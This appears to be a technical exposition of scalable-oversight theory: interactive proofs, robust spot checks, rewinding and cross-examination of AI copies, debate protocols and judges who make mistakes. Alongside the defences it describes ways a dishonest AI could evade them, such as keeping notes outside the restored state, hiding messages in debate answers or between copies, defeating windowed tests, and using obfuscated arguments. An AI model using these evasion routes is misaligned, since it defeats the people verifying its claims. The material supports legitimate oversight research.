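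To see why with a simpler oracle, suppose a person would find all 2^100 combinations acceptable, and an honest AI convinces the engineer of this. If the person's verdict on one random combination were changed, the claim would be false, but a dishonest AI could send the same messages as before. The engineer would notice only by asking the person about that combination, and even with a million questions the chance of this is below 10^−24. So an engineer who accepts the claim when it is true will almost always accept it when it is false in this way.

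According to this objection, an interactive proof is useful for AI safety only if it relativises, meaning it works with any oracle. Chen and colleagues quote this as the position of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute. Debate meets the condition because, with two competing provers, it reaches PSPACE whatever the oracle.

The team calls its rule a heuristic and has not defined precisely which results it excludes. The team would welcome an application that breaks the rule, since methods that do not relativise are often more powerful. The rule applies only when something like a human does the checking. If a program can check the whole task, the engineer can use sum-check as it stands. Meeting the condition is also not enough, because a shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not of the AI's.

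The result for random oracles may not apply to people. A random oracle's answer to one question reveals nothing about its other answers, but people's answers follow patterns. For example, someone who accepts a flood risk of one in 1,000 years will normally accept one in 2,000 years. The theorem rules out a protocol that works for every oracle, but not one that relies on such patterns. But an engineer who relies on them must know that they hold even in the cases an untrusted AI would choose to exploit.

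### No general shortcut

The engineer may not need all of PSPACE. Suppose reviewing a contract takes 1,000 separate judgements by a lawyer. The lawyer could make them all, so questioning the AI only saves the lawyer time.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that this is impossible in general. For some procedures that query a random oracle t times, the verifier must itself make a number of queries proportional to t, however many questions it asks the prover. The result holds even if the verifier only needs protection from provers with limited computing power, so cryptography does not help.

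Suppose the verdict depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is even. A dishonest AI picks one of the 1,000 questions at random, reverses the lawyer's answer, and runs the honest AI's program with the altered answer. The program produces a convincing proof of the wrong verdict, because that verdict would be right if the lawyer had given the altered answer. The program treats this answer like any other, so nothing in the proof shows which one was changed. The engineer can find the change only by asking the lawyer that question.

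If the lawyer answers 100 of the questions, the engineer has a 10% chance of finding the altered answer. The usual standard is to accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false claims with probability at most 1/3. Meeting it requires the lawyer to answer at least a third of the questions.

Barbara and colleagues also proved that, for some claims that normally need a certificate of t bits, the length of the AI's messages must be proportional to t, even if the verifier can make many more than t queries.

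### Robust procedures

The proof above relies on a procedure whose verdict can change when one answer changes. Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by excluding such procedures. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If a changed answer leads to different questions later, the definition counts only the wrong answers to the questions actually asked.

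Suppose a review with 1,000 judgements is 5%-robust and the AI reports the wrong verdict. Any list of answers that leads to this verdict must contain more than 50 wrong ones. If the lawyer checks q random answers, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is at most

(1 − ε)^q

| Robustness ε | Judgements needed to keep the risk of error at 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

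The number of judgements is proportional to 1/ε and, as in other spot checks, does not depend on the length of the procedure.

If the verdict is a simple majority vote, the engineer does not need the AI, because a random sample of the votes will show which side is ahead. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* acknowledges this about its own experiment, the first implementation of such a protocol. The oracle was a classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million such guesses. The verifier needed only 74 to 80 oracle queries to keep the risk of error below 2^−40, but it could have estimated the majority without a prover from about as many randomly sampled guesses.

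An AI becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose question 900 in the contract review depends on the lawyer's answers to the first 899. An engineer who randomly picks number 900 to check does not know what the question is. The AI can supply the question, but then it must also prove that the question is the right one.

### Questioning the AI about a robust procedure

In the protocol of Chen and colleagues, the lawyer checks a sample of the judgements, and the follow-up questions cover the rest of the procedure. That part is an ordinary program that picks the questions and combines the answers, so it can be turned into polynomials.

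If the program can write down all its questions in advance, the protocol works as follows:

1. The AI works through the whole procedure and makes a list of all questions and answers.
2. The AI proves, by answering random follow-up questions, that the list leads to the claimed verdict. This part is an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier needs only a few entries of the list. It is sure to work only if the correct list is far from every list that leads to the claimed verdict. For a wrong verdict, robustness guarantees this.
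3. The engineer asks the AI for those few entries, and the lawyer answers the same questions. If any answer differs, the engineer rejects.
4. The AI proves in a second interactive proof that the procedure really asks these questions about this contract.

The second interactive proof uses a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time. The verifier's work grows with the length of the contract and with the program's depth, the longest chain of steps that must run one after another.

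The AI has to predict the lawyer's answers very accurately. If it gets 1% of them wrong by honest mistake, a sample of 90 will contain at least one mismatch about 60% of the time. The engineer will then reject a correct verdict. To avoid this, the engineer would have to tolerate a few mismatches and check more answers.

### Checksums as a weak commitment

If later questions depend on earlier answers, the AI has another way to cheat. Suppose the review has two levels, and the first-level answers determine the second-level questions. Even if the final verdict is robust to a few altered first-level answers, those changes could lead to very different second-level questions. The AI could then use one version of the first level when it proves the verdict and another when it proves that it asked the right questions.

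To prevent this, Chen and colleagues have the AI start by sending a checksum of each level's list. A checksum is a short string that the AI calculates from the whole list, and no two lists close to the correct one have the same checksum.

For example, the positions in a list of seven yes-or-no answers can be numbered in binary from 001 to 111. The checksum combines the positions of the "yes" answers by writing a 1 in each place where an odd number of them have a 1, and a 0 elsewhere. If only answers 3 and 5 are "yes", their positions are 011 and 101, and the checksum is 110. Changing an answer combines its position with the checksum. This always changes the checksum, because no position is 000. Changing two answers also changes it, because two different positions never combine to 000. The correct list and the seven lists with one wrong answer differ from each other in at most two answers,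 so all eight have different checksums.

This is a weak commitment because there are 128 possible lists and only eight checksums, so 16 lists fit each checksum. But at most one of those 16 has one wrong answer or none. The interactive proofs force the AI to use a list close to the correct one, and the checksum then determines which close list it is.

The proofs go from the last level to the first. The AI proves that the lists lead to the verdict, which leaves the engineer with a few entries to check. The lawyer checks the answers in these entries, and the next proof shows that the questions follow from the lists at the earlier levels. This leaves a few entries to check at those levels, and the process repeats until the first level. Questions there depend only on the contract, so an ordinary interactive proof can confirm them.

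With d levels, the lawyer must make about d/ε judgements, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the desired certainty. The engineer's computer must also do some work for the checksums and proofs, and this work grows with the total number of judgements.

Chen and colleagues reduce both requirements in another version that uses cryptography. The AI commits to the whole list with a hash tree, which produces a short fingerprint and lets the AI reveal single entries later but not change them. The lawyer then makes 2/ε judgements, however many levels there are. If the list has too many wrong answers, the chance of missing all of them is at most 1/e², or about 14%. This version is secure only against an AI that can't break the hash function. Rewinding the AI to an earlier state can replace the cryptography.

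### Oracles with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues also consider procedures that are not robust. They show that a single query is enough if the oracle itself is a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any number.

Suppose, for example, that the oracle is O(x) = x² modulo 101, and the procedure needs the oracle's values at 3 and 5. The AI commits to a polynomial G for the questions, with G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5, so G(z) = 2z + 1. It also commits to a polynomial F for the answers, which should be F(z) = (2z + 1)². To give the second answer as 26 instead of 25, the AI has to commit to a different F. The engineer draws a random number u, the AI reveals G(u) and F(u), and the engineer checks F(u) against the oracle's value at G(u). The false F and the correct one agree at no more than two of the 101 points, so this one query exposes the lie with probability at least 98%.

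Unlike in the robust case, one wrong answer is enough to catch the AI. The impossibility proof does not apply because the answers are values of a low-degree polynomial, and changing one value changes almost all the others.

A database can serve as such an oracle if someone trustworthy extends it to a polynomial and calculates the requested values, but a lawyer cannot, because G(u) is usually not a meaningful question. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. If a model of the lawyer's judgement had the right algebraic form, the engineer could use it in the protocol, but the check would confirm only the model's output, which might differ from the lawyer's answer.

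*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes another way around the impossibility. The oracle digitally signs each answer, and the AI proves that it holds a complete record of correctly signed answers leading to the verdict. The procedure need not be robust, and the verifier does not have to query the oracle. But if the oracle is a lawyer, the lawyer must first answer all 1,000 questions for the AI and sign each answer. The method therefore saves time when many people want to verify the same review, but not when the aim is to spare the lawyer from doing the review.

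### A contract with one decisive clause

The usefulness of the robust protocol depends on how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a person who has to verify that every passage in a long contract is correct, a task that is not robust if taken literally.

Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and the lawyer approves it only if all of them are fair. One clause limits the supplier's liability to one euro, and the other 999 are fair. The lawyer should reject the contract, but an AI could get it approved by giving a false answer about that one clause. Checking 90 of the AI's answers at random would catch the false one only 9% of the time.

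The same procedure is robust for a contract with 100 unfair clauses, because 99 false answers would still leave one unfair clause to reject. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* requires robustness only for the input under review, so its protocol would work for this contract. But before relying on the protocol, the engineer would have to know that the contract has either no unfair clauses or many.

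Chen and colleagues defend robustness by pointing out that people make mistakes, and argue that a result would not mean much if a few different answers could change it. This is a good argument against the literal procedure. If a lawyer wrongly objects to 1% of fair clauses, a contract with 1,000 fair clauses would pass only about once in 23,000 reviews. In practice, a second lawyer would reread the clauses the first one objected to, which would remove most false alarms. The one-euro clause would still decide the verdict by itself, and its effect on the client is real even if lawyers sometimes misjudge clauses.

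Chen and colleagues also suggest that redundancy could make tasks robust, for instance by taking the majority answer from several people. This does not help if the procedure still requires every clause to pass. Suppose nine lawyers each judge all 1,000 clauses, making 9,000 judgements. If they all agree, changing five answers on the same clause would reverse the verdict, so the procedure tolerates only four wrong answers in 9,000. Keeping the error at 14% with 2/ε checks would take 4,500 judgements, while one lawyer could read the whole contract with 1,000. Adding lawyers would not solve the problem, because ε would stay below 1/2,000. Majority votes protect against mistakes spread over many clauses, but a dishonest AI can put all its false answers on one clause.

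Alternatively, 101 lawyers could each judge the contract as a whole. A clear majority would be robust, and a few random checks would confirm it. But each check would require a lawyer to read all 1,000 clauses. In the model, this is a single query, so the query count leaves out most of the work.

The client could also change the standard and accept any contract in which at least 90% of the clauses are fair. If 99.9% are fair, the verdict stays the same even when almost 10% of the answers are wrong, and the protocol needs few judgements. The protocol would then correctly confirm that the contract with the one-euro clause meets the standard.

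It is better for the lawyer to read the decisive clauses on liability, payment and termination in full and to use the protocol for the rest, where a few bad clauses would do little harm. This works if the lawyer can tell which clauses are decisive, but an AI that drafts the contract could put a harmful term elsewhere, for example in an appendix that defines "loss" so narrowly that the supplier never has to pay.

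Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. They also note that their verifier must have a description of the procedure, even if it lacks the time to carry it out. A law firm might be able to write down which questions to ask about a contract and how to combine the answers, but an engineer assessing the safety of a dam may not have a complete list of questions.

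## Cross-examination of separated copies and restored states

An AI that answers a series of questions in one conversation remembers them all, so it can fit each answer to the earlier ones. In cross-examination, the judge removes this memory by putting each question to a separate copy of the AI, or by returning the AI to an earlier state before each question. The AI then answers each question without knowing what else the judge has asked.

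Suppose an AI claims to have spread four inspections of the dam over three days, with no two on the same day. The claim is false, because at least two of the four must share a day. But if the engineer asks about only two of them in one conversation, the AI can say "Monday" the first time and "Tuesday" the second, whichever inspections come up. With two copies that cannot communicate, the engineer can do better:

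1. Draw two inspections at random and ask the first copy for the day of one of them.
2. Toss a coin. On heads, ask the second copy about the same inspection. On tails, ask it about the other one.
3. On heads, the two answers must match. On tails, they must differ.

The copies may have agreed on a plan beforehand. But each sees only its own question, so any plan amounts to two fixed lists, one per copy, that give a day for every inspection. The second copy's list must give the same day for at least two inspections, A and B. If the engineer draws A and B and asks the first copy about A, its answer cannot both match that day and differ from it, so the engineer catches the lie on at least one of the two coin outcomes. The engineer draws this pair with probability 1/6 and therefore catches the AI in each round with probability at least 1/12. Over 50 rounds with fresh copies, the AI passes with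 probability at most 1.3%.

Both ingredients are necessary. If the engineer chose the questions by a known rule, each copy could work out what the other would be asked, and the verifier could again check only claims in NP.

### Proofs with several provers

Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced multi-prover interactive proofs in 1988. The provers may agree on a strategy in advance but cannot communicate during the questioning. Babai, Fortnow and Lund later proved that MIP, the class of problems that such proofs can settle with a polynomial-time verifier, equals NEXP. NEXP is defined like NP, except that the certificate may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

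An operating manual for a dam with 100 floodgates would be a certificate of this kind if it prescribed a response to each of the roughly 10^30 combinations of working and jammed gates. The manual would be too long to print, but if the AI claims that one exists with no conflicts between related entries, its copies can answer questions about single entries as though they had it in front of them.

Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than NP, so the gain from combining separation with coins is certain. The gain of IP over NP is still a conjecture.

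Separation fixes the contents of the manual, but the verifier still has to find the conflict. If the manual has 10^30 entries and only one conflict, random questions about those entries will almost certainly miss it. In the proof that MIP = NEXP, the verifier therefore asks for values of polynomials that extend the manual, as in sum-check. Like sum-check, this method fails when the check depends on human judgement.

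### Cross-examination in debate

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination into AI debate in 2020, after ambiguous claims had caused problems in experiments with human debaters. Suppose a dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5; if the second, 5 and 7. Each claim is true on a reading of "between" that includes 5, but together they count 5 twice.

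Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the remedy of saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question this copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack. Here the opponent asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the second claim is false, because only 7 is left. If it says yes, the opponent attacks the step from the two smaller claims to the total. If copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

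In this example, the opponent could have asked for a definition at the start. Cross-examination becomes important when defining every term would take more text than the judge can read. The opponent can question the copies outside the main debate and show the judge only the answers that matter.

Cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. In an ordinary debate about the floodgate manual, a dishonest AI could invent each entry to suit the dispute at that moment. Copies saved at the start of the debate have no information about the dispute, so their answers form a fixed manual. The theory assumes that the opponent can predict those answers and find two that conflict. The opponent then shows the judge only those two. No step needs a polynomial, so the method still works if a person has to judge whether two entries conflict.

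| Who answers the judge | Problems the judge can settle | Works with any oracle | Needs an honest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI in one conversation | PSPACE | No | No |
| Two AIs in debate | PSPACE | Yes | Yes |
| Separated AIs that may collude | NEXP | No | No |
| Two AIs in debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Yes | Yes |

Language models are easy to copy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2023 work on debate that one can run the same model several times, or query it again with the earlier messages removed from its context.

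### Saving and restoring a state

A judge who controls the computer on which the AI runs can cross-examine it without an honest opponent. The judge saves the AI's state, asks a question, restores the state and asks another. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* calls this a rewindable interactive proof. In the mathematical model, the AI is a fixed function from the messages it has received to its next reply.

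In multi-prover proofs, two provers may use different books of answers, so part of the questioning compares them. A restored AI has only one book, so in the inspection example the engineer can skip the coin toss and ask about two different inspections each time. This catches the lie with probability at least 1/6 instead of 1/12.

The difference between restored states and separate provers is greater in longer examinations. Suppose a rewindable proof takes 100 questions and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3. To replace the restored states with two separate provers, the verifier asks the first prover all 100 questions and repeats one of them, chosen at random, to the second. If the first prover has adapted a single answer to the earlier questions, the comparison has only a 1% chance of detecting it. The guaranteed bound on the probability of accepting a false claim rises from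 33% to 99.3%. Bringing that bound below 1% would take about 690 runs with two provers, but only five with restored states.

The protocol in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* applies this to robust procedures, whose output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the human judgements change:

1. The AI carries out the whole procedure and encodes a record of every step, including all the questions to the human and the predicted answers. It keeps this record instead of sending it.
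2. The verifier saves the AI's state. To read an entry of the record, it restores this state and asks for that entry alone.
3. By questioning the AI about a few entries, the verifier checks that the record is close to a correct encoding of a run that leads to the claimed output.
4. The verifier draws about 1.8/ε of the human judgements at random and recovers each question and predicted answer from the record. A person answers the same questions, and the verifier rejects if any answer differs.

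The encoding spreads each piece of information over the record, so an invalid record is wrong in many places. Step 3 misses an invalid record with probability at most 1/12. Recovering the entries for step 4 fails with probability at most 1/12, and the random sample misses all the false answers with probability at most 1/6. A wrong output therefore passes with probability at most 1/3, even if the AI has unlimited computing power. For a procedure that is 5%-robust, one run takes 36 human judgements. Five runs take 180 and reduce the bound to about 0.4%.

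Restored states remove the need for the checksums or hash functions that held the AI to its record in the single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues. The number of judgements no longer grows with the number of levels in the procedure, and the honest AI's work is proportional to the procedure's length. The verifier must read the description of the procedure once, but can reuse this preparation for every input.

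### Two tests of rewinding

In the test with handwritten digits mentioned earlier, the procedure took majority votes of different sizes for each of 50 images, using the guesses of a classifier that was right 59.4% of the time. The number of oracle queries hardly changed with the size of the vote, as the formula for spot checks predicts. The votes were about 31%-robust, and 77 random checks of a record with 31% false answers all miss the false answers with probability 0.69^77, below 2^−41.

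| Guesses in the vote | Verifier's oracle queries (median) | Verifier's time compared with counting the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2^8 = 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| 2^20, about a million | 76 | 4 times as long |
| 2^26, about 67 million | 80 | One eighth |

The verifier saved time only when there were more than about seven million guesses. This comparison puts the verifier at a disadvantage because the program had computed all the guesses in advance and could look each one up in a fraction of a nanosecond. If each guess were a person's judgement, the number of queries would matter far more than the computing time. The experimenters also chose images whose votes were at least 12.5%-robust, so the test does not measure how common robust procedures are.

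A second test compared rewinding with cryptography. Flock is a fast system for proving that a computer has correctly evaluated a hash function many times. The prover normally commits to its record by hashing it. The experimenters replaced this step with restoring the prover's state before each query, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. On the largest instance, its time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds.

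Part of the saving came from the hashing itself, and part from entries that the prover never had to finish computing because the verifier didn't ask for them. The verifier could also accept a much lower level of security. A prover that calculates its own questions from a hash can retry in private until it gets easy ones, so Flock aims to make cheating take about 2^128 attempts. A restored prover gets only one attempt, which the verifier sees, so an error of about 2^−42 is enough.

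### Memory outside the saved state

All these guarantees fail if the AI keeps any memory that the verifier doesn't restore. An AI agent that can write to a file might note that the engineer has asked about page 41, and read the note after the restore. A database, a message to another AI or a log on a server could also preserve this information. If the developer trains the model on the first answers before asking the next question, the new weights carry information too.

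The engineer therefore has to control and restore the whole environment. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* suggests trusted hardware or a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state the engineer can save. An engineer who uses an AI over the internet usually cannot tell what the provider has stored. The saved state must also include the AI's source of random numbers, or an honest AI may answer the same question differently by chance. If two honest answers disagree 1% of the time, at least one of 20 comparisons will fail in 18% of examinations.

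Questions can also leak information. If the engineer asks the second copy, "Are you sure the load is only 40 tonnes?", the question reveals the first copy's answer. Consistent answers may still be false. If every copy gives the same wrong rainfall figure, comparing their answers will not expose the error, and the engineer has to look up the original measurements.

### An opponent instead of random search

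Coins matter in all these single-AI methods because the judge doesn't know where the error is. If an honest opponent knows, it can point to the error, and the judge hardly needs coins.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure how many bits a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. In their protocol, one AI, Alice, writes out a computation as a series of elementary steps that each combine two bits into one. The other, Bob, either accepts the result or gives the number of a step he claims is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, then reads that step's two inputs and output in Alice's record and checks the step. Alice loses if it is wrong, for example if she has written that "1 or 0" equals 0.

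For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most

log₂ s + 3

bits. With about a million steps, Bob's number takes 20 bits and the step itself takes three. Without Bob, a judge could be confident of finding a single wrong step only by checking nearly the whole record.

The same method shortens debates that are not about a computation in the first place. A judge might normally need to read a whole debate of polynomial length and work out who has won. Alice can write out that working too, and Bob can point to a wrong step in it. The judge then checks one step of the judge's own reasoning. The paper proves that reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for every problem in PSPACE. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows the judge a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the input's length.)

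This also handles the contract in which one clause limits the supplier's liability to one euro. Random checks would probably miss that clause, but an honest opponent points it out, and the lawyer only has to judge that clause. The review doesn't have to be robust, because the opponent's objection is as easy to check when there is one bad clause as when there are a hundred.

Tossing coins would hardly let the judge read even less. If the right answer may depend on any of the n bits of the input, a judge without coins has to read at least log₂ n bits, and a judge with coins who may be wrong up to a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3. For an input of a million bits, these minimums are 20 and 17.

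The proof uses pairs of inputs that differ in only one bit but have different right answers. For each pair, one can construct a debate that fits both inputs. The first AI argues as it honestly would for one input, and the second as it honestly would for the other. A judge who doesn't read the differing bit cannot tell the two cases apart and is wrong in one of them. Over all possible debates, a judge who tosses no coins and reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits in each debate can look at less than an eighth of the input. Such a judge is therefore wrong in at least 7/16 of the cases. Tossing coins to choose among such judges does not help, because each of them is wrong in at least that share of cases.

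Alice still has to commit to her record before Bob chooses a step, just as an author has to finish a report before a spot check. But Bob's choice no longer has to be unpredictable, because he is looking for the error and Alice cannot hide it from him by knowing his method. The judge reads less, but soundness no longer holds against every possible prover. It now depends on the assumption that one of the two AIs is honest and able to find the error. If Alice and Bob collude, the judge learns nothing from the 23 bits.

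### Coins that neither debater controls

Debate still needs random coin flips when human judgement is random. In their 2023 work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate doubly efficient if the honest AI needs little more time than the task takes, and the judge needs far less. One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and experts may disagree about which studies have them.

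Suppose 75% of experts would call a certain study flawed. The procedure should then leave it out with probability 75%, and someone has to make the draw. If Alice made it, she could choose the outcome that suits her argument, and so could Bob. They make it jointly instead:

1. Alice states the probability, 0.75.
2. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each name a number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number.
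3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. If the result is at most 0.75, the study counts as flawed.

If the copies name 0.62 and 0.85, the sum is 1.47 and the result is 0.47, so the study counts as flawed. If either copy draws its number evenly from the whole range, the result is evenly distributed too, whatever number the other names. The numbers have to come from separated copies because a debater who heard the other's number first could choose the sum.

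Bob may stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice has stated a wrong probability. The judge then puts that one question to human raters. If the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins.

The weak point is a series of errors that are each too small for the raters to detect. If a contract has to pass 1,000 judgements and Alice lowers each probability from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that the contract passes falls to 37%. The theorem therefore requires that if all the probabilities change by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. For a fixed K, the number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, but it does grow with K². Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed question, so the result doesn't show that the protocol is practical.

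### Errors that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater can defeat an honest opponent with an argument whose flaw neither of them can locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring contest. The honest debater runs a standard test, which proves that the number has smaller prime factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

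- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- It has no prime factor above X.
- Therefore it has no smaller prime factors at all.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two claims is false, but can't say which without learning where the factors lie. The judge could choose one half of the range by coin toss and have the debaters divide it again. But reaching a single number takes about a thousand divisions, and if each choice is a guess, the chance of arriving at the factor is around 2^−1,000. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because the dishonest debater's copies don't know where the flaw is and so have nothing to contradict each other about.

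In this case a judge might be persuaded to trust the honest side, since checking a primality test is much easier than finding a factor. But Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct such obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and these looked much like honest ones. An honest explanation for a layperson can also run to dozens of steps, and an error in any one might invalidate it. The dishonest debater can then claim that there must be a mistake somewhere in the honest explanation, just as the honest debater does about the obfuscated argument.

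They conclude that the judge can trust an argument only if a random search would have found its flaws. The argument must be short enough to search, or robust enough that only many flaws together could overturn it. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a judge checks a certificate using random coin flips. If the opponent cannot find the error, the judge has only ordinary spot checks.

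Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by covering only procedures that the honest AI can carry out in full. Bob can then run the procedure himself and compare each step with Alice's. This excludes conclusions that an AI reached by intuition or by a method too long to spell out for a person.

In prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, one AI (the prover) breaks up an argument and the other (the estimator) estimates how likely each part is to be true. This shifts the task of finding the flaw to the prover. In the RSA example, the estimator can give each of the two claims a probability of 50%. To win, the prover has to pick a claim whose estimate is wrong, which requires knowing which side of X the factors lie on. Neither the dishonest prover nor the estimator knows this. According to the summary of the result in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026),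 honest debaters can then win with computing resources comparable to those of a dishonest opponent.

The guarantee again holds only for stable arguments. Suppose an honest prover gives a sound argument with 100 independent steps, and the estimator assigns each step a 99% probability of being correct. No single estimate is far off, but together they make the conclusion only 37% likely. The prover has no large error to point to, so the judge may reject the argument.

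### Other information in the transcript

Even if the judge reaches the right verdict, the debate can influence the judge's other beliefs. In an example from Holland and colleagues, an AI has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It selects accurate evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause, though nobody asked it to determine the cause.

They study this effect in the doubly-efficient protocol with jointly tossed coins. Alice knows a hidden yes-or-no fact. In every round, she raises the probability that she states by a small amount Δ if the fact is true, and lowers it by Δ if it is false. Bob's estimates have random errors of their own, so he doesn't notice a small enough shift, and Alice's chance of winning stays almost the same. But the outcomes of the draws now lean slightly in one direction. After T rounds, the information that they carry about the hidden fact is at least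 proportional to

min(1, Δ²T)

The transcript reveals more of the fact as the number of rounds grows, until it has revealed most of it. With a shift of one percentage point, this takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, for the same reason that it takes thousands of tosses to recognise a slightly biased coin. The proof that Alice still wins holds only for much smaller shifts, below 1/2,400 even for the least sensitive procedures, and with shifts that small it would take millions of rounds. The theorem is therefore better evidence that debates with correct verdicts can contain hidden messages than that short debates do contain them.

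As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to the average of Alice's deviations over the last W rounds. Random errors largely cancel in an average while a constant shift does not, so a window of 100 rounds can reveal shifts about ten times smaller than a single round can. An honest Alice still wins with probability at least 3/5, while an Alice whose constant shift is large enough for the window to detect wins with probability at most 1/150. The judge must do more work to check the longer window. A debater could also escape the test by alternating the direction of the shift in a pattern the intended reader knows, since the deviations would then average out.

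Debate cannot in general keep confidential data from the judge either. Chiesa and colleagues point out that if both AIs receive the data, a dishonest one can pass it to the judge. They also prove that for some procedures the opponent and the judge can recover the data even when only the honest AI has it and everyone follows the rules.

Hidden messages are a particular danger for cross-examination, because an engineer may want to show one copy's answer to another and ask for comments. The first copy could then encode the engineer's questions in its answer's wording for the second to read. To keep the copies separate, the engineer has to collect all the answers before showing any to another copy.

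## Judges who make mistakes and tire

In most of the theory so far, the verifier carries out every check correctly. A human judge makes mistakes and gets tired, and so can miss an error and accept a false claim, or see an error that isn't there and reject a true one.

Zhang and colleagues build these mistakes into the theory of interactive proofs. In the 2025 version of their model, which *Trust but Verify* (2026) summarises, the judge confirms valid answers and identifies errors until reaching a fatigue limit of T rounds. A false claim survives all T rounds with probability at most q^T, where q is its chance of slipping through one round. More rounds before the limit can only help such a judge. In the newer version, the judge can make mistakes in any round, so each extra round also adds a chance of error.

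### Three chances in one check

Take the organiser who checks an AI's conference schedule by drawing from a list of 100 requirements. Three numbers describe each check:

- q is the highest chance that the check passes a false claim if the judge carries it out correctly. If one requirement out of 100 fails, a random draw misses it 99% of the time, so q is 99%.
- c is the lowest chance that the judge carries out the check correctly.
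- a is the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer, meaning a true answer that the judge can check and that is enough to pass.

The structure of the task determines q. The other two numbers have to come from evidence about the judge and the AI, and they have to hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. In particular, c has to hold even if the AI gives accurate answers but arranges them to be hard to check.

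A false claim fails if the check would expose it and the judge carries the check out correctly. The chance of this is at least c(1 − q), so a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q)

For example, if a check exposes a false claim half the time and the judge gets nine checks in ten right, the claim passes with probability at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. This is the worst case, in which every check the judge gets wrong ends in a pass.

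This formula does not include a, the quality of the AI's answers, so the bound holds however a dishonest AI answers.

### Adding up passed checks

The judge keeps a running score, called the evidence value, which starts at 1. The judge divides it by 1 − c(1 − q) after each passed check and rejects the claim at the first failed check. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below δ, the judge accepts only when the evidence value reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a risk of 5%.

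With the 55% bound from the example, the values after each passed check are 1.8, 3.3, 6.0, 10.9, 19.9 and 36.1. The judge therefore accepts after the sixth pass.

To see why the threshold works, suppose that the claim is false and the value is currently M. The next check passes with probability at most 0.55, which raises the value to M/0.55. Otherwise the value drops to 0. The average after the check is therefore at most

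0.55 × M/0.55 = M

So the value cannot rise on average, whatever the AI answers and the judge asks next, and its average at the end of the review is at most 1. The value is at least 20 when the judge accepts and never negative otherwise, so if the judge accepts with probability p, the average is at least 20p. Therefore 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 5%.

This argument doesn't require the rounds to be independent, and the judge may choose each question based on the earlier answers. The odds that a claim is true also depend on how many of the claims that reach the judge are false, so a value of 20 doesn't mean odds of 20 to 1. For example, if nine out of ten claims that reach the judge are false, and the judge accepts 5% of the false ones and all the true ones, then 31% of the accepted claims are false.

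For a true claim defended by an honest AI, every round needs an adequate answer and a correctly executed check. If the judge needs K passes, the chance of acceptance is at least the product

a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K

With a = 0.99 and c = 0.9, each round succeeds with probability 0.891, and all six succeed 50% of the time. A judge who uses six checks to reject 95% of false claims may therefore also reject half of the true ones.

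### Too few checks and too many

The risk of accepting a false claim sets a minimum number of checks, and the risk of rejecting a true one sets a maximum. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, each check passes a false claim 20% of the time if the judge makes no mistake. The judge's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points per round, and the AI always answers adequately. The targets are to accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones.

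| Checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 98.5% | No |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 91.8% | Yes |
| 11 | Less than one in a million | 80.1% | Yes |
| 12 | Less than one in a million | 78.0% | No |

Any length from 2 to 11 checks is acceptable here. With a less reliable judge, the minimum can exceed the maximum, and then the theory cannot guarantee both targets at any length.

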